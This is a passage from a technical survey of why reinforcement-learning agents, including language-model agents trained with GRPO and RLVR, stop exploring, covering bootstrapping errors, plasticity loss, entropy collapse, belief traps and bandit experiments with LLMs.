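while the action's true value is 9. After a thousand trials of the action, the estimate is 1.8 and matches its target perfectly. If another action is worth 5, the agent prefers that one, so it seldom reaches the state where it could correct the original error.

Bootstrapping can also produce estimates that are too high. Suppose two actions in the next state are both worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 1 or −1. Q-learning uses the higher of the two, which is 1 with probability 3/4 and averages 0.5. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes another source of overestimation, which is that neural networks generalize between states. If two consecutive states look alike, raising an action's estimate in the first can also raise its estimate in the second,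 and so raise the next learning target.

Q-learning eventually corrects such errors if the agent stores every value separately and keeps trying every action, but it may not when the agent uses a neural network. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree that has rewards only at its leaves. Every attempt passes through the root, but each leaf appears in only some attempts, so the agent mostly updates the root using poor estimates of the nodes below it. Because the network shares weights between states, these updates can also spoil estimates that were already correct.

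*DisCor: Corrective Feedback in Reinforcement Learning via Distribution Correction* proves that in some tree-structured tasks with H levels, the number of full updates needed grows at least in proportion to γ^(−H), where γ is the discount factor, even if the algorithm has every transition. At γ = 0.9, this factor is about 190 for 50 levels and 38,000 for 100. Updating the leaves first and working upwards avoids the exponential growth. The paper's algorithm, DisCor, approximates this order by giving more weight to transitions whose targets are probably accurate. On several robot-manipulation tasks, its final success rate was 50 percent higher than that of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside a value network.

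An agent can also use fewer estimates in each chain by learning from an *n-step target*, which adds up n observed rewards before it uses an estimate. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tests this on a longer version of the 20-step chain, with 256 to 4,096 positions and data that cover all of them evenly. A deep Q-network with 1-step targets matched its own targets about as well as one with 64-step targets did, but its estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

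According to *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), when an agent evaluates blocks of h actions together, the accumulated error scales with 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, blocks of ten actions reduce this factor from 100 to about 10. But long targets include the results of whatever actions the data contain, so they work best if those actions were nearly optimal over short stretches.

### Networks that rely too much on early data

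In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define *primacy bias* as a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. In one experiment, they trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

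In a second experiment, an agent performed badly because it made nine updates per step. Nikishin and colleagues gave its *replay buffer*, the store of past transitions, to an agent with newly initialized networks. The new agent learned quickly, so the old one had failed despite having adequate data.

Their remedy was to reinitialize some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps, and the interquartile mean score on a set of control tasks rose from 501 to 656. Resets also improved an agent that learned control from images and another that played Atari games. Emptying the buffer as well made performance much worse.

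*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment on a simpler task and questioned whether overfitting explained the result. A network that had only overfitted would have accurate values for the data it had seen, but here those values grew enormously during the extra updates. Most agents recovered, though they took longer after more updates, and some got stuck.

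The growth probably started with overestimates of actions that were not in the data, which bootstrapping and the optimizer's momentum then amplified. When Hussing and colleagues kept the policy close to the recorded actions, the values grew much less. Scaling the value network's internal features to a length of 1 stopped the growth in this experiment. On a wider set of tasks, this method with eight updates per step did about as well as resets with 32. *MAD-TD* (2024) instead stabilizes learning by adding a small amount of data from a learned model of the environment, which predicts the results of the current policy's actions.

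### Loss of plasticity

A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn from new data, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that research has moved from early overfitting toward causes that can be measured inside the network. *SingularClip* (2026) describes three:

- **Dormant units** respond to almost no inputs. They receive almost no gradient, so new data barely change their weights.
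- **Outdated optimizer statistics** are running averages of earlier gradients, which may point in the wrong direction for the current data.
- **A falling effective learning rate** occurs in networks with normalization layers. If the weights grow tenfold, the effective rate drops to a tenth.

In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) also describe cloned units, which duplicate each other and can trap gradient descent. They find that the compression that helps a network generalize on fixed data pushes it towards such traps.

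Reduced exploration may itself contribute to plasticity loss. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) study PPO, a widely used algorithm, with policies that add normally distributed noise to each action. As the noise's standard deviation σ shrinks, their lower bounds on the size of the gradient and the sharpness of the loss surface grow roughly like 1/σ and 1/σ². An agent that stops exploring too early may therefore become harder to retrain. This result covers one type of policy. Grieco and colleagues also note that researchers don't agree on what causes plasticity loss, and that many proposed causes have counterexamples.

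The remedies are better established than the causes, but none works everywhere. *AltNet* (2025) points out that full resets cause sharp drops in performance. Keeping several networks and resetting one at a time can soften these drops. Other methods reset only dormant units, or use regularization to limit how far the weights can drift. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) describes a regularizer that keeps each layer's largest singular value, the most the layer can stretch an input, near 1. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is less severe when tasks change gradually, so a designer can sometimes reduce it by blending one task into the next.

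*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) compared resets with layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a standard range. The experiments trained SAC on three control tasks with noisy observations. Averaged over the tasks, the advantage of resets grew with the noise, and resets alone beat the combination of both methods at every noise level. On the easiest task, neither method helped, and noise seemed to preserve plasticity. In the worst case, the value estimates diverged and the agent never recovered, which did more damage than gradual loss of plasticity.

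### Learning from another agent's experience

Even a healthy network can form false beliefs from data that were enough for another network to learn well. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of deep Q-networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on 57 Atari games. The active agent played for 200 million steps. The passive agent never chose an action during training, but learned from the same batches in the same order. It generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in an average of more than 75 percent of the states the active agent visited.

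The passive agent's estimates were similar to the active agent's only for the actions the active agent usually took. The passive agent's mistakes did not affect the data it learned from, so it got none of the corrective feedback that normally exposes an overestimate.

Ostrovski and colleagues then varied the design to find the cause:

| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It used the active agent's learning targets | Overestimation disappeared, but most of the performance gap remained |
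| It made more updates on the same data | Performance got worse |
| The active agent chose more actions at random | Performance relative to the active agent improved |
| 10 to 20 percent of its data came from its own play | The gap shrank substantially |
| Half of its data came from its own play | The gap disappeared |

Bootstrapping therefore amplified the problem but did not cause it. In another experiment, the *forked tandem*, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on data the original generated. Although the copy started with a good policy, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, even when it learned directly from complete observed returns. The network fitted the common actions well but extrapolated badly to the rare ones. The section "When trying the action could do harm" discusses methods for agents that must learn from fixed records.

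### Telling the causes apart

If forced trials show that an agent's estimate for an action is wrong, even though the agent already has plenty of data on that action, an evaluator can train new learners on the same records and examine the old network.

| Test | Set of models excludes the truth | Bootstrapping error | Network has stopped learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart with new weights, or the original prior, and the same learning rule | Error usually returns | Error usually returns | Error disappears |
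| Restart and learn from complete returns | Error remains | Error shrinks | Error disappears |
| Measure the old network's plasticity | Normal | Normal, unless values have diverged | Low |

The restarted learner should also collect some data of its own, as it did in the replay-buffer experiment by Nikishin and colleagues. Otherwise it may fail for the same reason a passive agent does. The complete returns must come from the policy being evaluated, and the comparison should cover only actions with many records.

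To measure plasticity, Bordne and Biedenkapp add random offsets to the network's current predictions, train a copy on these new targets for a fixed number of steps, and calculate

plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before.

If the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The score depends on the number of training steps, so a low score needs to be compared with that of a new network of the same design.

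With bootstrapping, a small difference between estimates and learning targets is weak evidence that the estimates are correct, as the 1-step network showed. The evaluator should compare the estimates with real returns and check whether each estimate is possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100.

To test the set of models, the evaluator compares the best-fitting model's predictions with the results of each action separately. If the seller tries each quantity 100 times, the competitor will produce 2 about 67 times with one quantity and 33 times with the other. The difference is about five standard errors, so a model with a single probability for both quantities cannot be right. Records of only one quantity would not reveal the difference. The evaluator can also simulate data from one of the agent's models. If the agent learns correctly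 from the simulated data but not in the real task, the problem is probably the set of models.

The causes can occur together. Diverging values can damage a network's plasticity, so a low plasticity score may result from bootstrapping errors. The designer can tell which problem came first by recording the largest estimated value throughout training. If the values exploded before plasticity fell, the designer should stabilize the learning targets, because the values may diverge again after a reset alone.

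## Keeping rare solutions reachable while training a language model

Language models usually learn from rewards through *policy-gradient* training, which directly raises the probabilities of actions that led to high rewards and lowers those of other actions. This training need not store an estimate of any action's value, so the model's belief about an action is implicit in the action's probability. If the probability of a good action falls far enough, the model stops sampling it and gets no experience that would raise the probability again.

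### How early luck concentrates probability

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, study a policy that chooses among three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy gives each action a preference θ_a, and the *softmax* formula turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = e^(θ_a) / Σ_b e^(θ_b).

The expected reward is J = Σ_b π(b) r(b). A small increase in θ_a raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on J gives the gradient

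∂J/∂θ_a = π(a) × (r(a) − J).

An action's preference therefore changes in proportion to its probability. Chung and colleagues start the best action at a preference of 0, the middle one at 3 and the worst at 5, which gives them probabilities of 0.6, 11.9 and 87.6 percent. J is then 0.089, and the gradient is 0.005 for the best action and 0.072 for the middle one, so training at first raises the middle action's preference about 13 times as fast as the best action's.

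The agent can't calculate this gradient, because it doesn't know the rewards. Instead it samples an action a, observes a reward R, and applies an update that equals the gradient on average, with a learning rate η:

- add η(1 − π(a))R to the preference for a;
- subtract ηπ(b)R from the preference for every other action b.

Suppose all three actions start with a probability of 1/3, η is 1, and the agent samples the middle action three times in a row. The probability of the middle action rises to 50, 63 and then 71 percent, while that of the best action falls from 33 to 14 percent. This happens in about 10.5 percent of runs. The middle action is worth 0.7, so the rewards were accurate, and the agent was unlucky only in which action it sampled.

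### When training commits to a bad action

The factor 1 − π(a) makes updates smaller as an action becomes dominant. To measure this effect, *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines the *committal rate*, which is how fast the total probability of the other actions would fall if the agent sampled one action forever. With the softmax update, it falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent is certain to sample another action eventually.

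*Natural policy gradient*, a variant that learns faster when the exact gradient is known, lacks this protection. It adds ηR/π(a) to the preference for the sampled action and leaves the other preferences unchanged. In the same example, repeatedly drawing the middle action raises its probability from 33 percent to 80, 91 and then 95 percent, and each further draw roughly halves the combined probability of the other two. The agent has a 22 percent chance of sampling the middle action first and never sampling anything else.

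Mei and colleagues prove that there is a general trade-off between speed and certainty when rewards have no noise. An algorithm without outside information about the best action can converge to it with certainty, but no faster than 1/t. A faster algorithm has a positive probability of failing. They describe natural policy gradient as the prototype for PPO, which is often used to train language models, but the theorem does not cover PPO itself.

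A designer can also influence commitment through the *baseline*, a number subtracted from every reward. The baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but it affects whether a mediocre reward raises or lowers the preference for the sampled action. For example, sampling the middle action lowers its preference if the baseline is 0.8 but raises it if the baseline is 0.5. Chung and colleagues compared a low and a high baseline that gave the updates the same variance. Some runs with the low baseline settled on the middle action, while all 15 runs with the high one reached the best action.

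One experiment ran natural policy gradient on two actions worth 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1. The share of runs that ended on the action worth 0 rose from 5 to 14 to 22 percent as the learning rate increased. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that using the policy's own expected reward as the baseline can restore convergence to the better action.

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that the plain softmax update converges to the best action even with noisy rewards, if the learning rate is constant and small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant learning rate. Both results assume that no two actions have the same average reward, and both concern the limit of an infinitely long run.

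A finite run can still end with nearly all the probability on the second-best action. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, considers a best action, a second one that is worse by a small gap Δ, and several much worse actions. Training moves probability from the bad actions to the two good ones. Unless the learning rate is tiny, one of the good actions, determined at random, has nearly all the probability by the time the bad actions are negligible.

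Lattimore proves that regret then grows linearly over a very long run unless the learning rate is at most of order Δ². For a gap Δ of 0.01, the rate must be at most of order 0.0001. With only two actions, a rate just below 0.01 would be small enough. The proof uses a continuous-time approximation. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), also by Lattimore, shows that regret grows logarithmically in ordinary discrete training if the rate is somewhat below Δ².

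### Comparing rollouts within a group

A language model's actions are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A rollout is a complete attempt at a problem, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks the result and typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, as the standard algorithm. It works as follows:

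1. Sample a group of rollouts for the same problem, and score each one.
2. Calculate each rollout's *advantage*, A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).
3. Make every token in a rollout with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits the change per update, and a penalty often keeps the model close to a reference model.

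If one of 16 rollouts succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and that of each failure is −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are 0 and the comparison provides no signal.

| Probability that a rollout succeeds | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Average number of groups until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 |
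| 0.01 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 625 |

If training returns to a problem ten times and the solution's probability stays at 0.001, the model has an 85 percent chance of never sampling it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems with no successful rollouts are the ones at the edge of the model's ability, where it most needs to learn something new.

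A rare solution can also become less likely relative to a common one on problems the model already solves. Suppose one correct method has a probability of 0.5 and another has 0.01. If each method is treated as a single action, the gradient for its preference is its probability times r(a) − J, and r(a) − J is the same for both. The common method's preference therefore rises 50 times as fast, although the rare method is just as good here and might be the only one that works on a harder problem.

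### Falling entropy

Researchers often track this narrowing by measuring *entropy*, −Σ π(a) ln π(a), averaged over the tokens the model generates. Three equally likely options have an entropy of 1.10. If one option has a probability of 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.11.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models from four families with three algorithms. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 percent and the models had made 76 percent of their eventual improvement. The performance R and the entropy H followed the curve

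R = −a e^H + b,

with a and b fitted to the data. As H approaches 0, R approaches b − a, so the curve predicts a ceiling once the entropy is used up. The fall comes mainly from tokens that were already likely and also had a high advantage, because making these more likely leaves less probability for everything else.

Higher entropy does not guarantee better results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 3- and 7-billion-parameter models still solved 61 and 71 percent of a set of mathematics problems. Another run used Clip-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens that cause entropy to fall. Accuracy in that run dropped from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps and never recovered. The answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so nearly all rollouts failed and most updates had no differences in reward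 to learn from.

### New solutions or more frequent old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model new solutions or only "sharpens" it by making solutions it could already find more likely. Most tests use *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only sharpens a model, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for a large k stays the same or falls.

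The best-known evidence for sharpening is in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025). Trained models did better than the *base models* they started from when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank during training. The base models could also already generate the reasoning found in the trained models' answers. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new reasoning patterns.

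Two analyses from November 2026 reach the same conclusion from less data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that, within 64 attempts, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but acknowledged that 30 problems is a small sample and that it had not tested recipes designed for prolonged training.

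Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They interpret this as sharpening because the base model could already solve almost all the problems. But sharpening alone would not be expected to raise pass@256, so the increase slightly favors the view that training also expands what the model can solve.

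*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a trained model going beyond its base model. The base model solved 69 percent of a set of hard programming problems at least once in 2,048 attempts, and by then further attempts were adding nothing. The best existing training method reached 64 percent with a single attempt, while the paper's method, which makes the model explore different strategies, reached 73 percent. The trained model therefore solved some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 2,048 attempts. It also solved 29.2 percent of new programming problems, compared with 22.0 percent after GRPO and 13.5 percent before training.

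These findings are compatible. GRPO can't reinforce a solution it never samples, so it is limited to solutions the base model finds by ordinary sampling. A different sampling method can find others. Part of the dispute is also about what counts as a new solution, which hardly matters to someone who needs the problem solved. A softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability, but a solution with a probability of 0.00001 has only a 2 percent chance of appearing in 2,048 attempts. If training raises that probability to 0.5, pass@k can't show whether the model discovered the solution or amplified it.

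Solutions that training makes rare may still be recoverable. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examined the choice of opening step separately from later steps in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training shifted the probabilities of opening steps 11 to 16 times as much as those of later steps, and the model could still complete a neglected approach once it had started. Interventions aimed at the opening step restored up to 38 percent of the range of solutions without lowering pass@1.

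Szot and colleagues' programming experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters, and Bangera and Gupta used a smaller one. Neither result shows what a much larger model can find with much longer training.

### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies keep rare solutions from disappearing, while others help the model find solutions it is not yet sampling. Only the second kind helps when every rollout fails.

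| Remedy | What it changes | Signal when every rollout fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy term | Favors uncertain tokens | Yes, but unrelated to success | Can produce different wording for the same idea |
| Looser clipping | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | None | Results vary between tasks |
| Pass@k objective | Rewards a set of attempts if any succeeds | None | Still needs one success |
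| Novelty bonus | Rewards unfamiliar outputs or situations | Yes | Novelty may have nothing to do with the task |
| Demonstrations | Show the model a solution directly | Yes | Need a source of good examples |
| Strategy prompts | Spread attempts over different plans | None directly, but such groups become rarer | Need a model that can plan |

A bonus for overall entropy works poorly for reasoning models, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). More selective versions do better. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited entropy term to each token's advantage, because entropy tends to be high at turning points in the reasoning, such as "because" and "however". KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, penalizes changes only for the few tokens that drive entropy down. Their results, reported in the *Recipe* documentation for the training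 library verl, show average gains over GRPO of 2.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

**Looser clipping** lets each update raise a rare token's probability further. With the usual limit of 0.2, an update stops increasing a token's probability once it has grown by 20 percent, so a token at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 per update, while a token at 0.9 can reach 1. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit, typically to 0.28 (*HEALing Entropy Collapse*, 2026). *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for random rewards, that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it. It also finds that tuning both limits can prevent entropy from collapsing in mathematics training. However, Szot and colleagues found Clip-Higher harmful across all their tasks,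 which involved programming, phone apps, simulated household chores and calls to software tools.

A pass@k objective maximizes the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its derivative with respect to p, k(1 − p)^(k−1), is the weight training gives to improving p. For k = 8, the weight is 7.5 when p is 0.01 and 0.06 when p is 0.5, whereas the ordinary objective gives both a weight of 1. Training therefore puts less pressure on problems the model already solves often, which helps keep their rarer solutions reachable.

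**Novelty bonuses.** Szot and colleagues tested a version of the RND bonus described earlier, which rewards unfamiliar outputs when an attempt fails. This bonus and an entropy term both made the model's tokens more varied, but neither got the model past the base model's limit. Outputs can vary without changing the result, for example through small changes in code syntax or in where the agent taps on a button.

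*Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states of the environment. The paper starts from a failure in ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulator, where GRPO could not teach an agent to turn on a red light bulb. The bulb was in another room, but the agent kept trying to use it without leaving the room it was in. The agent in the new method also writes itself tips after each attempt and uses them in some later attempts. Some training updates leave the tips out of the prompt, so the model learns to act well without them. The combined method scored more than twice as high as GRPO on ScienceWorld and 11.3 percent higher on WebShop, a simulated online store.

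A model that explores widely may get worse at its task. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) avoids this by training a separate explorer to produce useful attempts for the main model to learn from. The explorer does not need to do the task well itself.

**Strategy prompts.** In Szot and colleagues' method, the model writes a short plan before each action. It samples the plan at a higher *temperature* than the rest of its output, which makes unlikely options more likely. For example, if two plans have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the odds from 99:1 to about 10:1. The model also receives some of its earlier plans for the same task and has to propose a different one. Learning from failed plans helped more than learning from successful ones.

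In one phone task, the agent had to change a file's type from a menu. Ordinary sampling produced taps on slightly different points of the file name. When the agent sampled a plan before choosing an action, it produced taps on several controls, including the right one. This method barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, which solved almost none of the problems with or without it.

### Agents trained on direct routes

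Demonstrations can introduce solutions that a model would not find by itself, but they can also teach it not to explore. An expert who knows where to find a product goes straight to it, so the demonstration contains no mistakes or comparisons.

Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Clearing the Fog* that exploratory actions, such as opening the next page of results or going back, made up 0.10 percent of the actions in human expert demonstrations in WebShop. After supervised training on such demonstrations, they made up 0.00 percent of the agent's actions. Three methods of further training raised this share only to 0.11, 0.35 and 1.04 percent. At a rate of 0.1 percent and about four actions per rollout, only 6 percent of groups of 16 rollouts would contain any exploratory actions, so the agent could rarely learn whether such actions help.

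Guan and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with ones from a stronger model that kept a tree of its attempts, including dead ends and returns to earlier points. They selected successful attempts without unnecessary detours, then trained the agent further on pairs of actions, using simulated continuations to decide which action in each pair was better. Task success was about 10 to 15 percent higher on average than with the earlier methods.

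Training on tasks can reduce the exploration a model already does. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore three text-based environments for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions they discovered. GRPO training on tasks lowered this share from 28.5 to 18.8 percent for Qwen3-4B, and from 22.2 to 12.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The training did raise Qwen3-4B's average success rate on the tasks from 23.4 to 73.9 percent.

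Ye and colleagues then trained on both goals together, with one exploration rollout, rewarded for discoveries, for every five task rollouts. This raised Qwen3-4B's success rate to 77.2 percent, and to 79.5 percent when the agent could explore before receiving its task. An agent trained only on tasks gained nothing from the chance to explore first. In failed attempts, it repeated actions 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 24.9 percent for the agent trained on both goals.

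### Belief traps

An agent can also take a useful exploratory action and then learn to avoid it because of what it did later in the same attempt. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which the agent has to ask questions to identify something hidden. The paper measures the agent's distance from a solution as −ln b, where b is the probability the agent gives to the truth. This distance is 0.7 when b is 0.5 and 4.6 when b is 0.01.

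Zou and colleagues assume that the agent makes larger errors in updating its belief when it is already far from the truth. Beyond some distance, these errors cancel what it learns from the answers, and on average it stops making progress. They call this state a *belief trap*. An agent in one typically asks redundant questions until the attempt ends.

Suppose a good early question raises the estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, but the agent later falls into a trap and fails. If the question's advantage is calculated from the final result, it is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and training makes the agent less likely to ask the question again. If the calculation stops where the trap begins, while the estimate is still 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. GRPO doesn't use value estimates, but it has the same problem because it gives every token in a failed rollout the same negative advantage.

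Zou and colleagues prove that truncating the useless part reduces this bias. They also give a condition under which the bias always reverses the sign, but that condition cannot hold if values stay between 0 and 1, because b can't fall by more than 1 in total. Their measurements are stronger evidence. In failed rollouts on two tasks, the advantages of early tokens drifted below zero, and truncation reduced the drift.

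The T³ method ends a training rollout when the agent seems to have stopped making progress. In a number-guessing game, it ends the rollout when a guess contradicts earlier feedback. In a task with hidden circuits, it does so when three turns in a row fail to rule out any candidate. T³ raised GRPO's accuracy in the guessing game from 61.3 to 91.4 percent and PPO's accuracy in the circuit task from 61.7 to 77.8 percent. It also reduced token use by up to 34 percent.

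The gain depends on when rollouts are cut short. On the circuit task, ending rollouts at random with a probability of 0.1 per step raised accuracy to 69.0 percent, so shorter rollouts account for part of the gain. A probability of 0.5 lowered accuracy to 13.2 percent, because it ended many rollouts before the agent had learned anything. A designer also needs a measure of progress, which is easy to get when the remaining candidates can be counted. For a task about users' film preferences, the main version of T³ compared the agent's estimate with the true answer, which is possible only when the trainer already knows it.

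## How language-model agents treat options they have not tried

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still adapt during a task because the prompt it receives before each action contains the task, its earlier actions and their results. Researchers call this *learning in context*.

In the two-arm example, the prompt after the unlucky start would list one pull for each arm, with an average of 0 for A and 1 for B. If the model keeps choosing B, the entry for A never changes. UCB1 would still return to A, because its formula raises A's index as time passes. A language model has no such formula unless it works one out in its reasoning, so its choice depends on its training and the wording of the prompt.

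Many tests of this behavior follow the 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bandit problems described in words. As Karim and Keon summarize the study, only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it reasoned step by step and saw the history summarized rather than listed in full.

### Small models stop exploring early

Schmied and colleagues looked for the causes in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each model played 64 ten-armed bandits for 50 steps each. The smallest model tried 40 percent of the arms on average, and the two larger ones tried 65 percent. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three tried only about 25 percent. The models stopped trying new arms after about ten steps, so the 50-step limit does not explain why they left arms untried. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45 percent.

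The smallest model also tended to choose whichever action appeared most often in its history, even when that action gave a low reward. Schmied and colleagues gave the models histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. With many repetitions, the 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action 96 percent of the time. Each time a model with this bias takes an action, it becomes more likely to take it again. The 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action only 14 percent of the time, but it still favored the best action it had already tried.

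In another test, the largest model had to write out the UCB calculation before choosing. It identified the right arm in 87 percent of cases. It then chose the best of the arms it had already tried in 58 percent of those cases, and the arm its calculation favored in only 21 percent. Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

The models were better at using evidence than at gathering it. When they had to try every arm at the start, the largest model performed almost as well as UCB.

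### What training on bandits changes

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smallest model with reinforcement learning on its own reasoning and the rewards it earned. Its coverage fell at first, then rose to about 50 percent after 30,000 updates. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried action during training raised coverage to about 70 percent. The trained model was also less likely to copy frequent actions, but its bias toward them remained strong in histories with many repetitions.

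Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model in several ways on five-arm bandits with normally distributed rewards. Training runs lasted 50 rounds, and the tests lasted 300.

| Agent | Share of choices that were the best arm | Average reward | Suffix failures at round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 0.79 | 0% |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 79.8% | 1.01 | 1.6% |
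| Trained on worked examples of UCB | 81.3% | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB's choices | 85.7% | 1.05 | 7.8% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 1.04 | 3.1% |

Training improved average performance, but it also introduced runs in which the agent stopped choosing the best arm. With the training method that had the highest average, the agent tended to choose the best arm either almost always or almost never within a run.

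Each failure rate comes from 64 runs, so 7.8 percent is five failed runs and UCB's 3.1 percent is two, a difference that could easily be chance. The untrained model's rate of zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the model took the arm with the highest average in only 65 percent of rounds and so kept returning to every arm, including the bad ones.

The stronger evidence is the rule that the model wrote in its reasoning. The UCB version that served as its teacher scores arm a after t rounds as

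Q(a) + C √(ln t / N(a)),

where Q(a) is the arm's average reward, N(a) is its number of pulls, and C is 0.5. After training, 98 percent of the model's explanations contained a different formula:

Q(a) + C √(ln(N(a) + 1) / N(a)).

The learned formula omits the total number of rounds, t. While the agent ignores an arm, N(a) stays the same, and so does the bonus. Suppose the agent has pulled A once for a reward of 0 and B 19 times for an average of about 0.5. The teacher's formula gives A a score of 0.87 and B 0.70, so it selects A. The learned formula also gives B 0.70, but it gives A only 0.42. A's score stays at 0.42 for as long as the agent ignores it, while B's stays near or above 0.5, so the agent is unlikely ever to return to A.

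The reward for imitation helps explain this result. UCB took the arm with the highest average in 83 percent of the first 50 rounds, so a model could earn most of the reward by copying only UCB's greedy choices. Early in training, the model wrote the correct formula but made arithmetic mistakes. It later settled on the simpler version, and when it did not follow that version either, it chose the greedy arm more than 86 percent of the time.

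Training on worked examples kept the correct formula, but a model that had seen only rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic errors when rewards were negative, and sometimes did not act on its own calculations. A designer who trains an agent this way should therefore test it with longer runs and different reward ranges, and measure suffix failures as well as average reward.

### Names that act as priors

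Standard bandit algorithms ignore what an arm is called, whereas a language model reads the name and may expect more reward from "excellent" than from "awful". Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, measured this effect in a problem with three arms and ten turns. In the main condition, the arms always paid 75, 50 and 25. The study used four kinds of labels:

- random codes, such as "f4tjo5";
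- ranks, such as "Highest Reward" and "Lowest Reward";
- words with a positive, neutral or negative tone;
- descriptions that call on general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer choosing a field.

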